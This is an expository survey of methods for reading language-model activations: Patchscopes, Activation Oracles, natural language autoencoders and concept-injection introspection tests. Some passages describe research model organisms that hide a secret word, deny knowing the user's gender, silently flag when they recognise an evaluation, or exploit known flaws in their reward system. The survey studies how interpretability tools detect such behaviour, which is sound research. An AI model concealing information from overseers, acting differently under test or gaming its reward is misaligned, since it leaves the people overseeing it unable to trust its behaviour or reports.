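In most benchmarks, the activation and the verbalizer's own knowledge lead to the same answer. For example, a verbalizer asked for a country's currency knows the answer as soon as it can tell which country the activation is about. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* measures how well a model does on such benchmarks without any activation, by giving Llama 3.1 8B the source text and the question as an ordinary prompt.

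They compared this text-only baseline with two decoding methods that use the same model as target and verbalizer. Patchscopes inserts the activation of the last token. Latent Interpretation Tuning inserts the activations of all tokens from one layer into the verbalizer's first layer, after training the verbalizer on LatentQA, a dataset of questions and answers about activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over source layers 1 to 15 for the decoding methods.

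| Question | Text only | Trained decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| **Average** | **0.64** | **0.64** | **0.38** |

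With Ministral 8B, another language model, the averages were 0.68 for text only, 0.61 for the trained decoder and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

The comparison puts Patchscopes at a disadvantage because it receives one vector while the baseline receives the whole text. A tie means that a high score on these questions is not evidence of privileged information, which is information available from the model's internal states but not from its input. The trained decoder may still have used the activations.

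The Patchscopes figure is also uncertain. The average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the evaluation in sequence instead of in parallel on separate processors, which they attribute to non-determinism. The higher figure is still below the text-only baseline, but a difference of 0.1 between two Patchscopes setups could evidently arise by chance.

A decoder might match the baseline by recovering the source text from the activations and then answering as any language model would. To test whether the text can be recovered, the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from layer-15 activations. Given the activations of all tokens, it reproduced texts almost word for word, scoring about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. Given only the last token's activation, it scored between 3 and 13 and often kept the structure but changed the details.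 For example, it turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into a sentence about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

The researchers then gave the reconstructed texts and the questions to an ordinary copy of Llama. With reconstructions from all tokens, it answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 61% for the trained decoder on the same layer. This makes it plausible that the decoder also reconstructs the input text and answers from it, though it does not prove it. In that case, the activations contributed the input text, which the researcher already had.

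### Giving the two models different facts

A stronger test needs facts that only one of the two models has learned. The researchers invented 72 people and had other language models write 500 biographies and interviews about each, covering the person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. They trained the target model, but not the verbalizer, on these texts. The source prompt was "My name is", followed by the person's name, and the target prompts included "The country of origin for x".

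In one version, both the names and the facts were made up (for example, Gravos Brixuna's favourite sport is Zephyrball). When questioned directly, the trained target model recalled between 50% and 92% of the facts, depending on the category. Patchscopes and the trained decoder both scored 0.00 in all six categories.

These zeros could have other causes. The activation at a person's name may not contain their favourite sport, since the model may look it up only when a question requires it. A verbalizer may also be unlikely to write "Zephyrball", a word it has never seen, even if the activation encodes it.

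Another version of the data removes the problem with unfamiliar words. It uses ordinary names and real countries, foods and sports, but shuffles them among the people, so that Mohammad Aziz comes from France instead of Pakistan. The trained decoder named the target's newly learned country for only 3% of these people and the original country, which fits the name, for 94%. The researchers conclude that verbalizers rely on their own knowledge even when it conflicts with the target's. But the target began as an ordinary Llama model with the same associations between names and countries. Its activation for "Mohammad Aziz" could still have carried "Pakistan" after the extra training, so this result does not show which model the answer came from.

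The reverse experiment, in which the verbalizer was trained on facts about invented people and the target was not, gives clearer evidence. A method that only reported information stored in the target would score zero, but Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50, and the trained decoder between 0.12 and 0.45. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since each category had at most ten possible answers. But the target had never been given the invented answers, so even those guesses must have come from the verbalizer.

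The scores were about the same when the target had learned the facts as when it had not. For people who were not in the verbalizer's training data, Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and the trained decoder 0.24. A simple classifier trained on the target's activations averaged 0.25, compared with about 0.10 for guessing among ten equally common answers. The activations therefore seem to have held a little information about these people, but the scores don't clearly show that either decoding method used it.

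One might instead use a decoder from another model family. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, a chapter of an online course, note that when a Patchscopes output makes no sense, it is hard to tell whether the source model, the target model or the prompt is responsible. They suggest inserting the activation into several target models. Agreement between unrelated models would be reassuring, but disagreement may only mean that one of them cannot decode the activation. A trained Ministral decoder had an accuracy of 0.00 to 0.20 on activations from Llama, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for a Llama decoder. In one example, the Ministral decoder gave Japan as the country of origin for a passage about paella.

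### Counting an answer at any target layer

The experiments on Llama scored Patchscopes by the same generous rule as the original attribute tests, accepting a right answer from any target layer. This gives the verbalizer many chances to guess. If each of n independent answers is right with probability p, the probability that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the answers at 32 layers were independent and each had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. In practice the answers are not independent, since they share a prompt and an activation. If they were all identical, the overall chance would stay at 2%, so the true figure normally lies between 2% and 48%.

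An experiment in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* shows how much the scoring rule can matter. The researchers asked a text-only model each question about the shuffled people 32 times with different random seeds, and counted a question as correct if any answer was right. For favourite sports, accuracy rose from 0.03 with one try to 0.19, close to Patchscopes' 0.24. For board games it rose from 0.00 to 0.19, compared with 0.27 for Patchscopes. For food and drink it stayed at zero, and Patchscopes scored 0.00 and 0.01. There are many more dishes and drinks than well-known sports and board games, so repeated guessing helps less. A model that makes 32 independent tries needs a success rate of 0.9% per try to score 0.24.

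The rule also affects the original comparison between Patchscopes and probes, which are classifiers trained to predict an attribute from an activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six of twelve tasks, although it needed no training data. However, the probe made one prediction for each activation, while Patchscopes had a try at every target layer. The extra tries could have raised its score considerably by luck on the question of whether a substance is a solid, a liquid or a gas, where Patchscopes scored 92% and the probe 74%. Luck is less likely to explain the scores of 48% and 5% for naming a company's chief executive, but on that task the probe could only choose among names in its small training set.

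Counting success at any layer does little harm if chance hits are very rare. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) applies such a rule to both Concept Lens and a random ranking. The random ranking placed the right concept among the top ten at some layer in at most 0.08% of cases, compared with 23% to 62% for Concept Lens. Chance hits are rare because each concept is ranked against the model's whole vocabulary.

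Concept Lens also limits the influence of the verbalizer's preferences. The model first proposes candidate concepts, partly from the source text. The method then ranks them by how closely each matches the activation, regardless of how likely the model was to write them. When the candidates were held fixed, swapping in an activation from a different text sharply changed which concept ranked first, so the ranking depends on the activation. But the method can only find concepts that the model proposes, and the candidates included the right one in only 30% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the method.

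### Rewording the question

A small change in the wording of the decoding prompt can change the answer, even when the activation and the verbalizer are fixed. The Llama experiments included rewordings such as "The monetary unit of x" for "The official currency of x". Across all tasks, such changes lowered accuracy by an average of 0.044 for the trained decoder and 0.014 for Patchscopes. Accuracy had less room to fall for Patchscopes because its answers were already wrong more often. On the question of where a food comes from, however, one rewording lowered accuracy by as much as 60%.

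The researchers also wrote prompts that suggested a wrong answer, either as a tentative guess or as a certainty. In one example, the source text mentions a New Zealand fifty-cent coin. When the prompt tentatively suggested the forint, the trained decoder answered with the New Zealand dollar instead. When the prompt said the currency must be the shekel, the decoder gave that answer, which came entirely from the prompt's wording. Across the tasks, misleading prompts lowered accuracy more than neutral rewordings did, especially for the trained decoder.

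The wording of the source prompt can also affect what is decoded. In another experiment, the source text described one of the invented people without naming them and ended with "Their name is", and the task was to decode the name from the activation. When both models had learned the same shuffled facts, Patchscopes recovered the full name in 15% to 19% of cases with the closing phrase and in none without it. The phrase prompts the target model to work out the name at that position, so a researcher who left it out might wrongly conclude that the model could not identify the person.

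With some decoding prompts, little of the answer can come from the prompt's wording or the verbalizer's own knowledge. The clearest example is the prompt that makes a model repeat the inserted token, because it mentions no topic and offers no options. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this prompt to predict a model's next token, so they could also check each answer against the token the model ranked highest at the end of the original run.

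Results on LLaMA2 were stable across five random sets of examples that differed in both length and tokens. This is good evidence, at least for the upper layers, that the choice of examples did not produce the answers. The researchers also tried a version without examples, in which padding came before a single token. It kept the token at its original position but generally did worse. The examples therefore do contribute to the result, by supplying the instruction to repeat a token. All five sets put an arrow between each token and its copy, so the test does not show how other formats would perform. Stability on a copying task also does not imply stability for open questions about a person or a country.

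### What Patchscopes claims

Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that information can be decoded from an activation with the help of the layers after the patch, and none of these results contradicts that. Those layers have no access to the source text, so in the largest-city example, whatever identifies the country must have come from the activation or the target prompt.

If patching in an activation from layer 5 produces the answer "New York City", the layers after the patch could have retrieved the name, so the answer doesn't show that GPT-J had already retrieved it by layer 5. When the verbalizer is an unmodified copy of the target, a correct answer still shows that the target can get from the activation to the city. It doesn't show this when the verbalizer is a larger model or has had extra training, because the verbalizer may then contain facts that the target does not.

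## Decoders trained to read activations

Patchscopes relies on a model that was never trained to read activations, which may be why the placeholder, scale and wording affect its answers so much. A verbalizer trained on many activations with known answers could become less sensitive to all three. Training improves the answers and removes some settings that researchers would otherwise tune by hand. But the choice of tokens and the wording of the question still matter, and the training data now affect the answers too.

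### How an Activation Oracle receives activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the target model and learns through a small set of added weights. A typical prompt is:

`Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?`

Each "?" is a placeholder for one activation. Here, all three come from layer 18 of the target model as it reads a film review. If h is the oracle's state at a placeholder after its second layer, and v is the activation, the method computes:

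new state = h + v × (length of h / length of v)

Because of the rescaling, researchers don't have to find a suitable scale for each vector. The formula also gives "?" and the activation equal weight in the new state, which would risk contamination in an untrained decoder. But "?" appears in every training example, whatever the right answer is, so the oracle can learn to ignore it.

Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the placeholder's state with the activation. Training then made the states just before the replacement grow 20-fold when the activation entered after the first layer, and 100,000-fold when it entered after the second. This probably happened because replacement discards these states, so nothing in training keeps them small. Adding the activation to the placeholder's state instead solved the problem.

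The training set has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the text before or after the tokens whose activations it receives. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true, and 64,000 are questions about the instructions a chat model is following. The researchers used about 20 wordings for each kind of yes-or-no question. They also varied the position of the activation by a few tokens, because a fixed position led to "brittle generalization".

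Training the decoder helped on a test from the previous section, in which the target has learned shuffled facts about people that the verbalizer has not. In a new version with 100 people, accuracy on open models rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for an oracle. The source prompt contained only a name, and often only three to five people shared an answer, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

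### One token or the whole text

Karvonen and colleagues also tested how the results depend on which activations the oracle receives. Most of their target models withheld information. In the Taboo test, the model hints at a secret word but never says it. In the gender test, the model assumes the user is a man or a woman but denies knowing which. The researchers gave the oracle either the activations of every token in the source prompt or a single activation from a position likely to be informative, which for Taboo and gender was the token that opens the assistant's turn.

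The full sequence did better on every evaluation except Taboo. With an oracle trained only on questions about a chat model's instructions, switching from the full sequence to one token raised Taboo accuracy from 4.4% to 21.6%. On the gender test, using only the last ten tokens raised accuracy from 0.970 to 0.995.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a later study, suggests why Taboo is different. It used another kind of trained decoder, which writes a free-form description of an activation. The descriptions mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Averaging activations over wider stretches of text made the word steadily harder to recover.

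They found a different pattern when a model had made up a missing fact, such as the status of a request. Activations throughout the made-up passage were about equally likely to reveal the invention, and averaging over more of them helped until the window extended beyond the passage. The best number of tokens therefore depends on how widely the information is spread. Researchers usually don't know this in advance, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using the full sequence by default.

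More activations can also help decoders answer open-ended questions. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle why a model was about to revise its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. With about 20 activations, it matched a model that answered the same question from the text.

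Part of such a gain may come from reconstructing the text, which is easier with more activations. Karvonen and colleagues used mostly single activations in their yes-or-no training questions because an oracle could answer many of them by reconstructing the full text.

The choice of layer affected accuracy less on simple questions than on tests of hidden information. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a text was similar for activations from 25% to 75% of the way through the target model, including two depths that the training set did not cover. On the tests of hidden information, accuracy was lower at 75% than at 50%.

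### The same tokens in a different context

Bauer and colleagues designed a test of whether an oracle uses more than the identity of the tokens whose activations it receives. They keep these tokens identical and change only the text before them. For example, "so the answer is 12" could follow a correct calculation in one text and a mistaken one in another. The activations differ because attention has brought in information from the earlier text. An oracle that only recovers the words would give the same answer both times.

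The researchers report a "significant uplift" on this test with an improved training method. They replaced the questions about a chat model's instructions with questions about the target's own reasoning, written to be hard to answer from the preceding text alone. They also trained on text the target had generated, supplied activations from five layers, and doubled the strength of the inserted vector. Across all 11 tests in their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310.

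The improvement shows that training affects how much an oracle relies on context. But the test measures only whether the answers differ meaningfully, not whether they are right. An oracle could pass by reconstructing the earlier text from the activations. The test therefore rules out the simplest shortcut, but it doesn't show that the oracle extracts any information that a reader of the whole text wouldn't have.

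### The wording and order of the question

For each test with secrets, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions, chose the better one on separate validation data, and reported its result. Using separate data avoids the worst selection bias, but a single score does not show how much the wording mattered.

An oracle can also have a default answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often answered "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. However, its score for "Yes" relative to "No" was usually higher in the sycophantic cases, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The activations had influenced the oracle's scores, but its answers didn't show this because it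 defaulted to "No". AUC also varied less with the wording of the question.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then gave an oracle an activation from before the symbol and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment (real use), systematically varying the form of the question.

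The researchers put the two options in both orders, and asked with and without a prefix that forced the oracle to choose one. They scored each order separately and the average of the two. With activations from three depths, this gave 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 ways of reading the oracle's answer. The best one named deployment first, used the forced prefix and took the activation at 75% depth. The table compares it with the same readout from the model without the oracle's added weights. The last column shows the AUC that model would have if its answers were reversed, which turns an AUC of a into 1 − a.

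| Benchmark | Oracle | Untrained model | Untrained model, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.562 | 0.431 | 0.569 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.716 | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.702 | 0.294 | 0.706 |
| Triggers | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.488 |
| **Median** | **0.632** | **0.362** | **0.638** |

With this prompt, the untrained model separated the cases about as well as the oracle, but mostly in the wrong direction. A researcher without labels would not know to reverse its answers. When Donnelly and colleagues instead chose the untrained model's own best readout, its median was 0.580. The oracle's advantage then shrank from 0.27 to 0.05, so most of that advantage came from using a prompt that suited the oracle.

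Even the oracle's 0.632 is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked the best of 18 readouts on the same four benchmarks. The best linear probe at the same position reached only 0.661. The activations at that position may therefore contain little usable information about the symbol, however the question is worded.

### Blind spots from training

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles were worse at reading Taboo models after training on those models' activations. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, using the same questions and answers each time. The table gives the results for models trained only on Taboo conversations.

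| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no secret word | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The blind spot depended on the oracle's training, not on the model under study. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". The oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

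The oracle probably learned to ignore the trace of the secret word because it was present in all the training activations, whatever the right answer was, and so never helped the oracle answer. The information still seems to reach the oracle's later layers, where a linear probe could identify the secret word far more often than chance, though the probe may partly have detected which model the activation came from. Removing the oracle's added weights from layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to name the word, which also suggests that it had received the information but failed to report it.

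The experiment covers one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all requests for the secret. Still, if an oracle's output omits something, a researcher should also try an oracle trained on different data.

### Describing an activation without a question

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the researcher's question altogether. Their method, developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses two modified copies of the target model:

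1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding. A fixed prompt tells it to describe the vector, and it writes a few short passages.
2. The reconstructor reads the description, without the activation or the original text, and produces a vector.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a vector close to the original activation. It also teaches the reconstructor to get closer.

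The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If the reconstructions have an average squared error of 3, and predicting the average activation every time gives an error of 10, the score is 0.7. The published decoders score 0.6 to 0.8.

The score itself controls for the scaffold. If the prompt made the verbalizer write the same description for every activation, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the average activation, and the score would be at most 0. A score of 0.6 or more is possible only if the descriptions depend strongly on the activations. Inserting the vector at the embedding layer also prevents contamination from the placeholder.

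When a decoder's prompt is fixed, the question can't suggest the answer. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The decoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, although nobody had asked about languages. The researchers later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. If they had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, a "yes" could have been a guess suggested by the question. They also trained question-answering oracles, and simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction.

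However, a fixed prompt only keeps the wording constant. It doesn't show what another prompt would have produced, and several other choices remain:

- **Scale.** The verbalizer is sensitive to the length of the inserted vector. The researchers chose the length using a short training test and did not adjust it afterwards.
- **Layer.** In a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, a decoder for a layer just before the midpoint revealed that the model knew about these flaws. A decoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual flaws but not this general knowledge.
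- **First training examples.** Without preparatory training, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore wrote the first descriptions, after reading the source text and imagining what a language model would be thinking about. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and its style persisted through later training.

The descriptions also contain many false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often true when they were about general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings by other methods.

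### Identifying an activation or explaining it

A description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of an activation that responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description might add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can already recover the activation from those words, the added explanation does not improve the reconstruction score. A false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might score equally well.

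Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from descriptions to see which ones mattered for reconstruction. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the text also hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score depends on closeness to the right topic, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be closest. All the claims tested were about the source text, so the test doesn't show whether true claims about the model's reasoning help reconstruction more than false ones.

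Interventions provide better evidence for such claims. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the decoder's description of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse and reconstructed a vector from each version. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the original activation made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect. Šekrst and Geld accept that the successful edits show a causal link, but point out that this evidence comes from the intervention, not from the reconstruction score.

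In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured how well reconstruction separates true descriptions from false ones. A reconstructor turns each candidate description into a vector, and the test checks which vector is closest to the activation. The description written for an activation was closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It was closer than versions of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. That is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, so the reconstructor may not have distinguished them at all.

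This result may have causes other than small differences in wording. Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, although these decoders often make false claims. If the changed claim was already false, the test compares two false descriptions, which pulls the result towards 50%. The figure also comes from only 35 cases with one released decoder. A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor is an unlikely cause, because rewording a description without changing its meaning did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting a description of another conversation.

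A decoder can also get a high reconstruction score by quoting the source text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a decoder that receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens and reconstructs the last one. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard decoder. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, instead of a description, scored 0.64. The decoder scored about 0.8, so much of its score could have come from copying.

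A better reconstruction score does not always mean a more useful description. In Bazzani and Mossing's 500 rounds of training, all of their evaluations improved during the first 100. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model had used to solve a math problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

### Comparing descriptions with the text under 32 prompts

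Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions contain information that the target model cannot report from the text. They used Qwen3-8B and three kinds of documents: blog posts by authors in three age groups, book excerpts from three historical periods, and English essays by speakers of nine native languages. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

Qwen then had to identify the author's age group, the period or the native language from either the document or descriptions of activations at four to eight random positions in it. The researchers repeated this with 32 wordings of the question, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. This result is stronger than the one in the previous section, where the trained decoder only tied with a text-only baseline, and it does not depend on a single choice of prompt.

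The 32 wordings changed only the question put to the model that read the descriptions, so the result doesn't show how much the descriptions depend on the verbalizer's own prompt. Qwen also received eight samples for each position, or 32 to 64 descriptions per document, which gave it many chances to find a useful clue.

Some of the advantage may come from the verbalizer's training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the first training examples, and the verbalizer may have learned from them to comment on features of a text that Qwen would not normally mention. The text did contain clues to the answers, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both received only the documents.

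## Asking a model to report a concept inserted into its activations

A researcher can add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects anything, instead of training a decoder. The model's answer depends on the question's wording, but studies differ on how much.

### The experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the experiment on Anthropic's Claude models:

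1. The model reads "Tell me about bread", and the researcher saves the activation at the last token before the reply. Subtracting the average activation for other words leaves a vector that represents bread.
2. A new prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
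3. On injected trials, the researcher adds the vector to the model's activations at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer. On control trials, the researcher adds nothing.

A trial counted as a success if the model answered coherently and said yes before naming the right concept. The order matters because the vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model could write it out of context and then infer the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with an injected concept. None of the production models reported a thought in 100 control trials.

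### What the question contributes

The question is part of the scaffold. Its wording raises the possibility of an injection and encourages the model to say yes and name a concept.

To test the effect of the announcement, Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Opus 4.1 said yes on 20% of trials without a vector and 42% of trials with one, but only 2 of the 50 answers given with a vector hinted at the concept. Most successes in the original experiment therefore seem to depend on the announcement.

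The model might also say yes just because doing so lets it talk about bread. Lindsey tested this by also telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate was 18%, close to the original 20%, so this possibility explains little of the effect.

The conversation before the question can also suggest the concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with the large open models Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In the standard prompt, the model has already replied "Ok" to the explanation. Replacing this reply with the injected concept, such as "Bread", raised Qwen's rate of correct identification at layer 35 from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection rose less, and neither model reported a thought on control trials.

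### Detection and false positives

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, define the main measures:

- The detection rate is the share of injected trials on which the model reports an injection.
- The false-positive rate is the share of control trials on which it does so.
- The introspection rate is the share of injected trials on which it reports an injection and also names the right concept.

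The table shows why a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. The last column gives the chance that a reported injection is real when half of the trials are injected. The Gemma figures come from Macar and colleagues. The others come from *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), which put a document about introspection in the prompt.

| Model | Detection | False positives | Reports that are right |
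|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% | about 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | 10.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with the document | about 73% | 97% | 43% |

The first and fourth rows have almost the same detection rate. But Gemma before post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) reports injections just as often when there are none, so its reports don't indicate whether a concept was injected. Llama has the highest detection rate in the table, yet injecting a concept made it less likely to report one.

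An observed false-positive rate of zero is an uncertain estimate when there are few control trials. Lederman and Mahowald ran 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With no false positives in 30 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

Correct identification must be checked separately from detection, because an injected vector for "bread" can make the model write "bread" even if it detected nothing. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and 74.8% of these wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is.

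### Does the vector make the model say yes to anything?

Injecting a vector might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Control trials, which ask the question without injecting a vector, can't rule this out. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers.

However, *Introspection or entropy*, a LessWrong post, points out that such a test can miss a large effect. Suppose injection raises the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 4 on every question. If the difference starts at −10, as it might for "Is the Earth flat?", the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, and the model still answers "no". If it starts at −3, as it might for the question about the injection, the probability rises from 5% to 73%. The model would then seem to detect the injection, although the vector raised the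 logit difference equally on both questions.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. With a strong injection at the first layer, the difference rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions. Across all layers and strengths, the two shifts were almost perfectly correlated. *Introspection or entropy* compared the shifts in 14 open models and found an average difference of only 0.013 between them, but the models varied widely. The shift on the detection question was 4.14 larger than on the factual questions in one small Qwen model and 2.79 smaller in OLMo-7B.

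In the two models that Lederman and Mahowald studied, the vector did not have this general effect. When they applied the logit lens to factual questions, injection left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its usual value in most layers.

They also used stricter controls that kept the wording of the experiment but asked about something else. At one of the settings where Qwen detected injections well, it said yes on 29% of trials when asked whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. It said yes on 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Some of its detections therefore probably reflect a tendency to agree with strange claims in this format. But at the layers where they ran these controls, it said yes more often to the real question, typically on 30–60% of trials.

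In another control, Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen a transcript of the experiment and asked whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said yes about as often as when asked about itself, though it had no evidence about the other model. At some early layers it said yes more often about itself, which they first took as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. They later rewrote the long transcript prompt to ask about Qwen itself, and the rate of yes answers at those layers was also low. The gap had come from the length of the prompt, so they withdrew that interpretation.

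### Changing the wording

Macar and colleagues tested seven versions of the prompt in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, keeping the layer and strength the same for each model:

- The original prompt, a version that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and a version that claimed only 20% of trials were injected all gave moderate detection without false positives.
- A version that rewarded detection but penalised naming any concept also worked.
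- A version that required a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen.
- A version that described injections as being "on the tip of your tongue", and one that did not mention injection at all, gave less detection and more false positives in both models.

The researchers call the ability "somewhat robust", which is a fair description of these results. But their abstract reports 0% false positives across diverse prompts, which is not true of the last two versions.

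Pearson-Vogel and colleagues varied the prompt more widely, combining each of four descriptions of the intervention with one of five background documents or none. The descriptions said that the researcher had changed the model's activations (true), that the researcher had changed its weights (false), that some concept was "more salient", or, in poetic language, that a concept might be "echoing". The documents were the one about introspection in language models, a poetic text, a text about gardening, a history of introspection in psychology, and "Lorem ipsum" filler as long as the first.

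They measured balanced accuracy, for which 50% is chance:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (detection rate + 1 − false-positive rate)

Qwen2.5-Coder 32B reached 84% accuracy with the best prompts, but only 42% to 70% with the true description. With that description and no document, accuracy was 50.1%, and injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With the document about introspection, accuracy was 70%, and injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. No other document brought accuracy above 57% with this description, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain the effect of the document about introspection.

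With the "more salient" description, the filler worked best, raising accuracy from 68% to 84% although it contains nothing about introspection. Accuracy also reached 84% with the false description and the document about introspection. High accuracy here means that the model's answers differ between injected and control trials, not that it correctly identifies what the researcher did.

The document also had different effects in different models. In Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered accuracy with the true description from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because false positives rose to 97%. The prompt may have encouraged these false positives. It described half of the trials as controls, but then included the statement that a concept "has been injected into this message" even on control trials.

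*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compared two prompts with nearly the same content, one a single instruction and the other a dialogue in which the model had already replied "Ok". Both asked for a number instead of yes or no. By the paper's criterion, Lindsey's result appeared in the Llama 3.1 models with both prompts, in Qwen3-32B only with the single instruction, and in the Qwen2.5 models with neither. The effect was weak in the smaller Llama model, which, with the single instruction, reported an injection on 35.8% of injected trials and 19.6% of control trials.

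### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the researchers changed the prompt. The four versions that worked in both of Macar and colleagues' models kept the announcement and mainly changed the incentives or the stated odds. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed the question itself. A model can be robust to the first kind of change and sensitive to the second. Judging whether a concept seems salient may also be easier, since the model could do so from the concept's effect on its processing without detecting any intervention.

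The choice of model also matters. The same document had opposite effects in Qwen and Llama, so robustness in Gemma 3 27B is weak evidence about a Qwen2.5 model.

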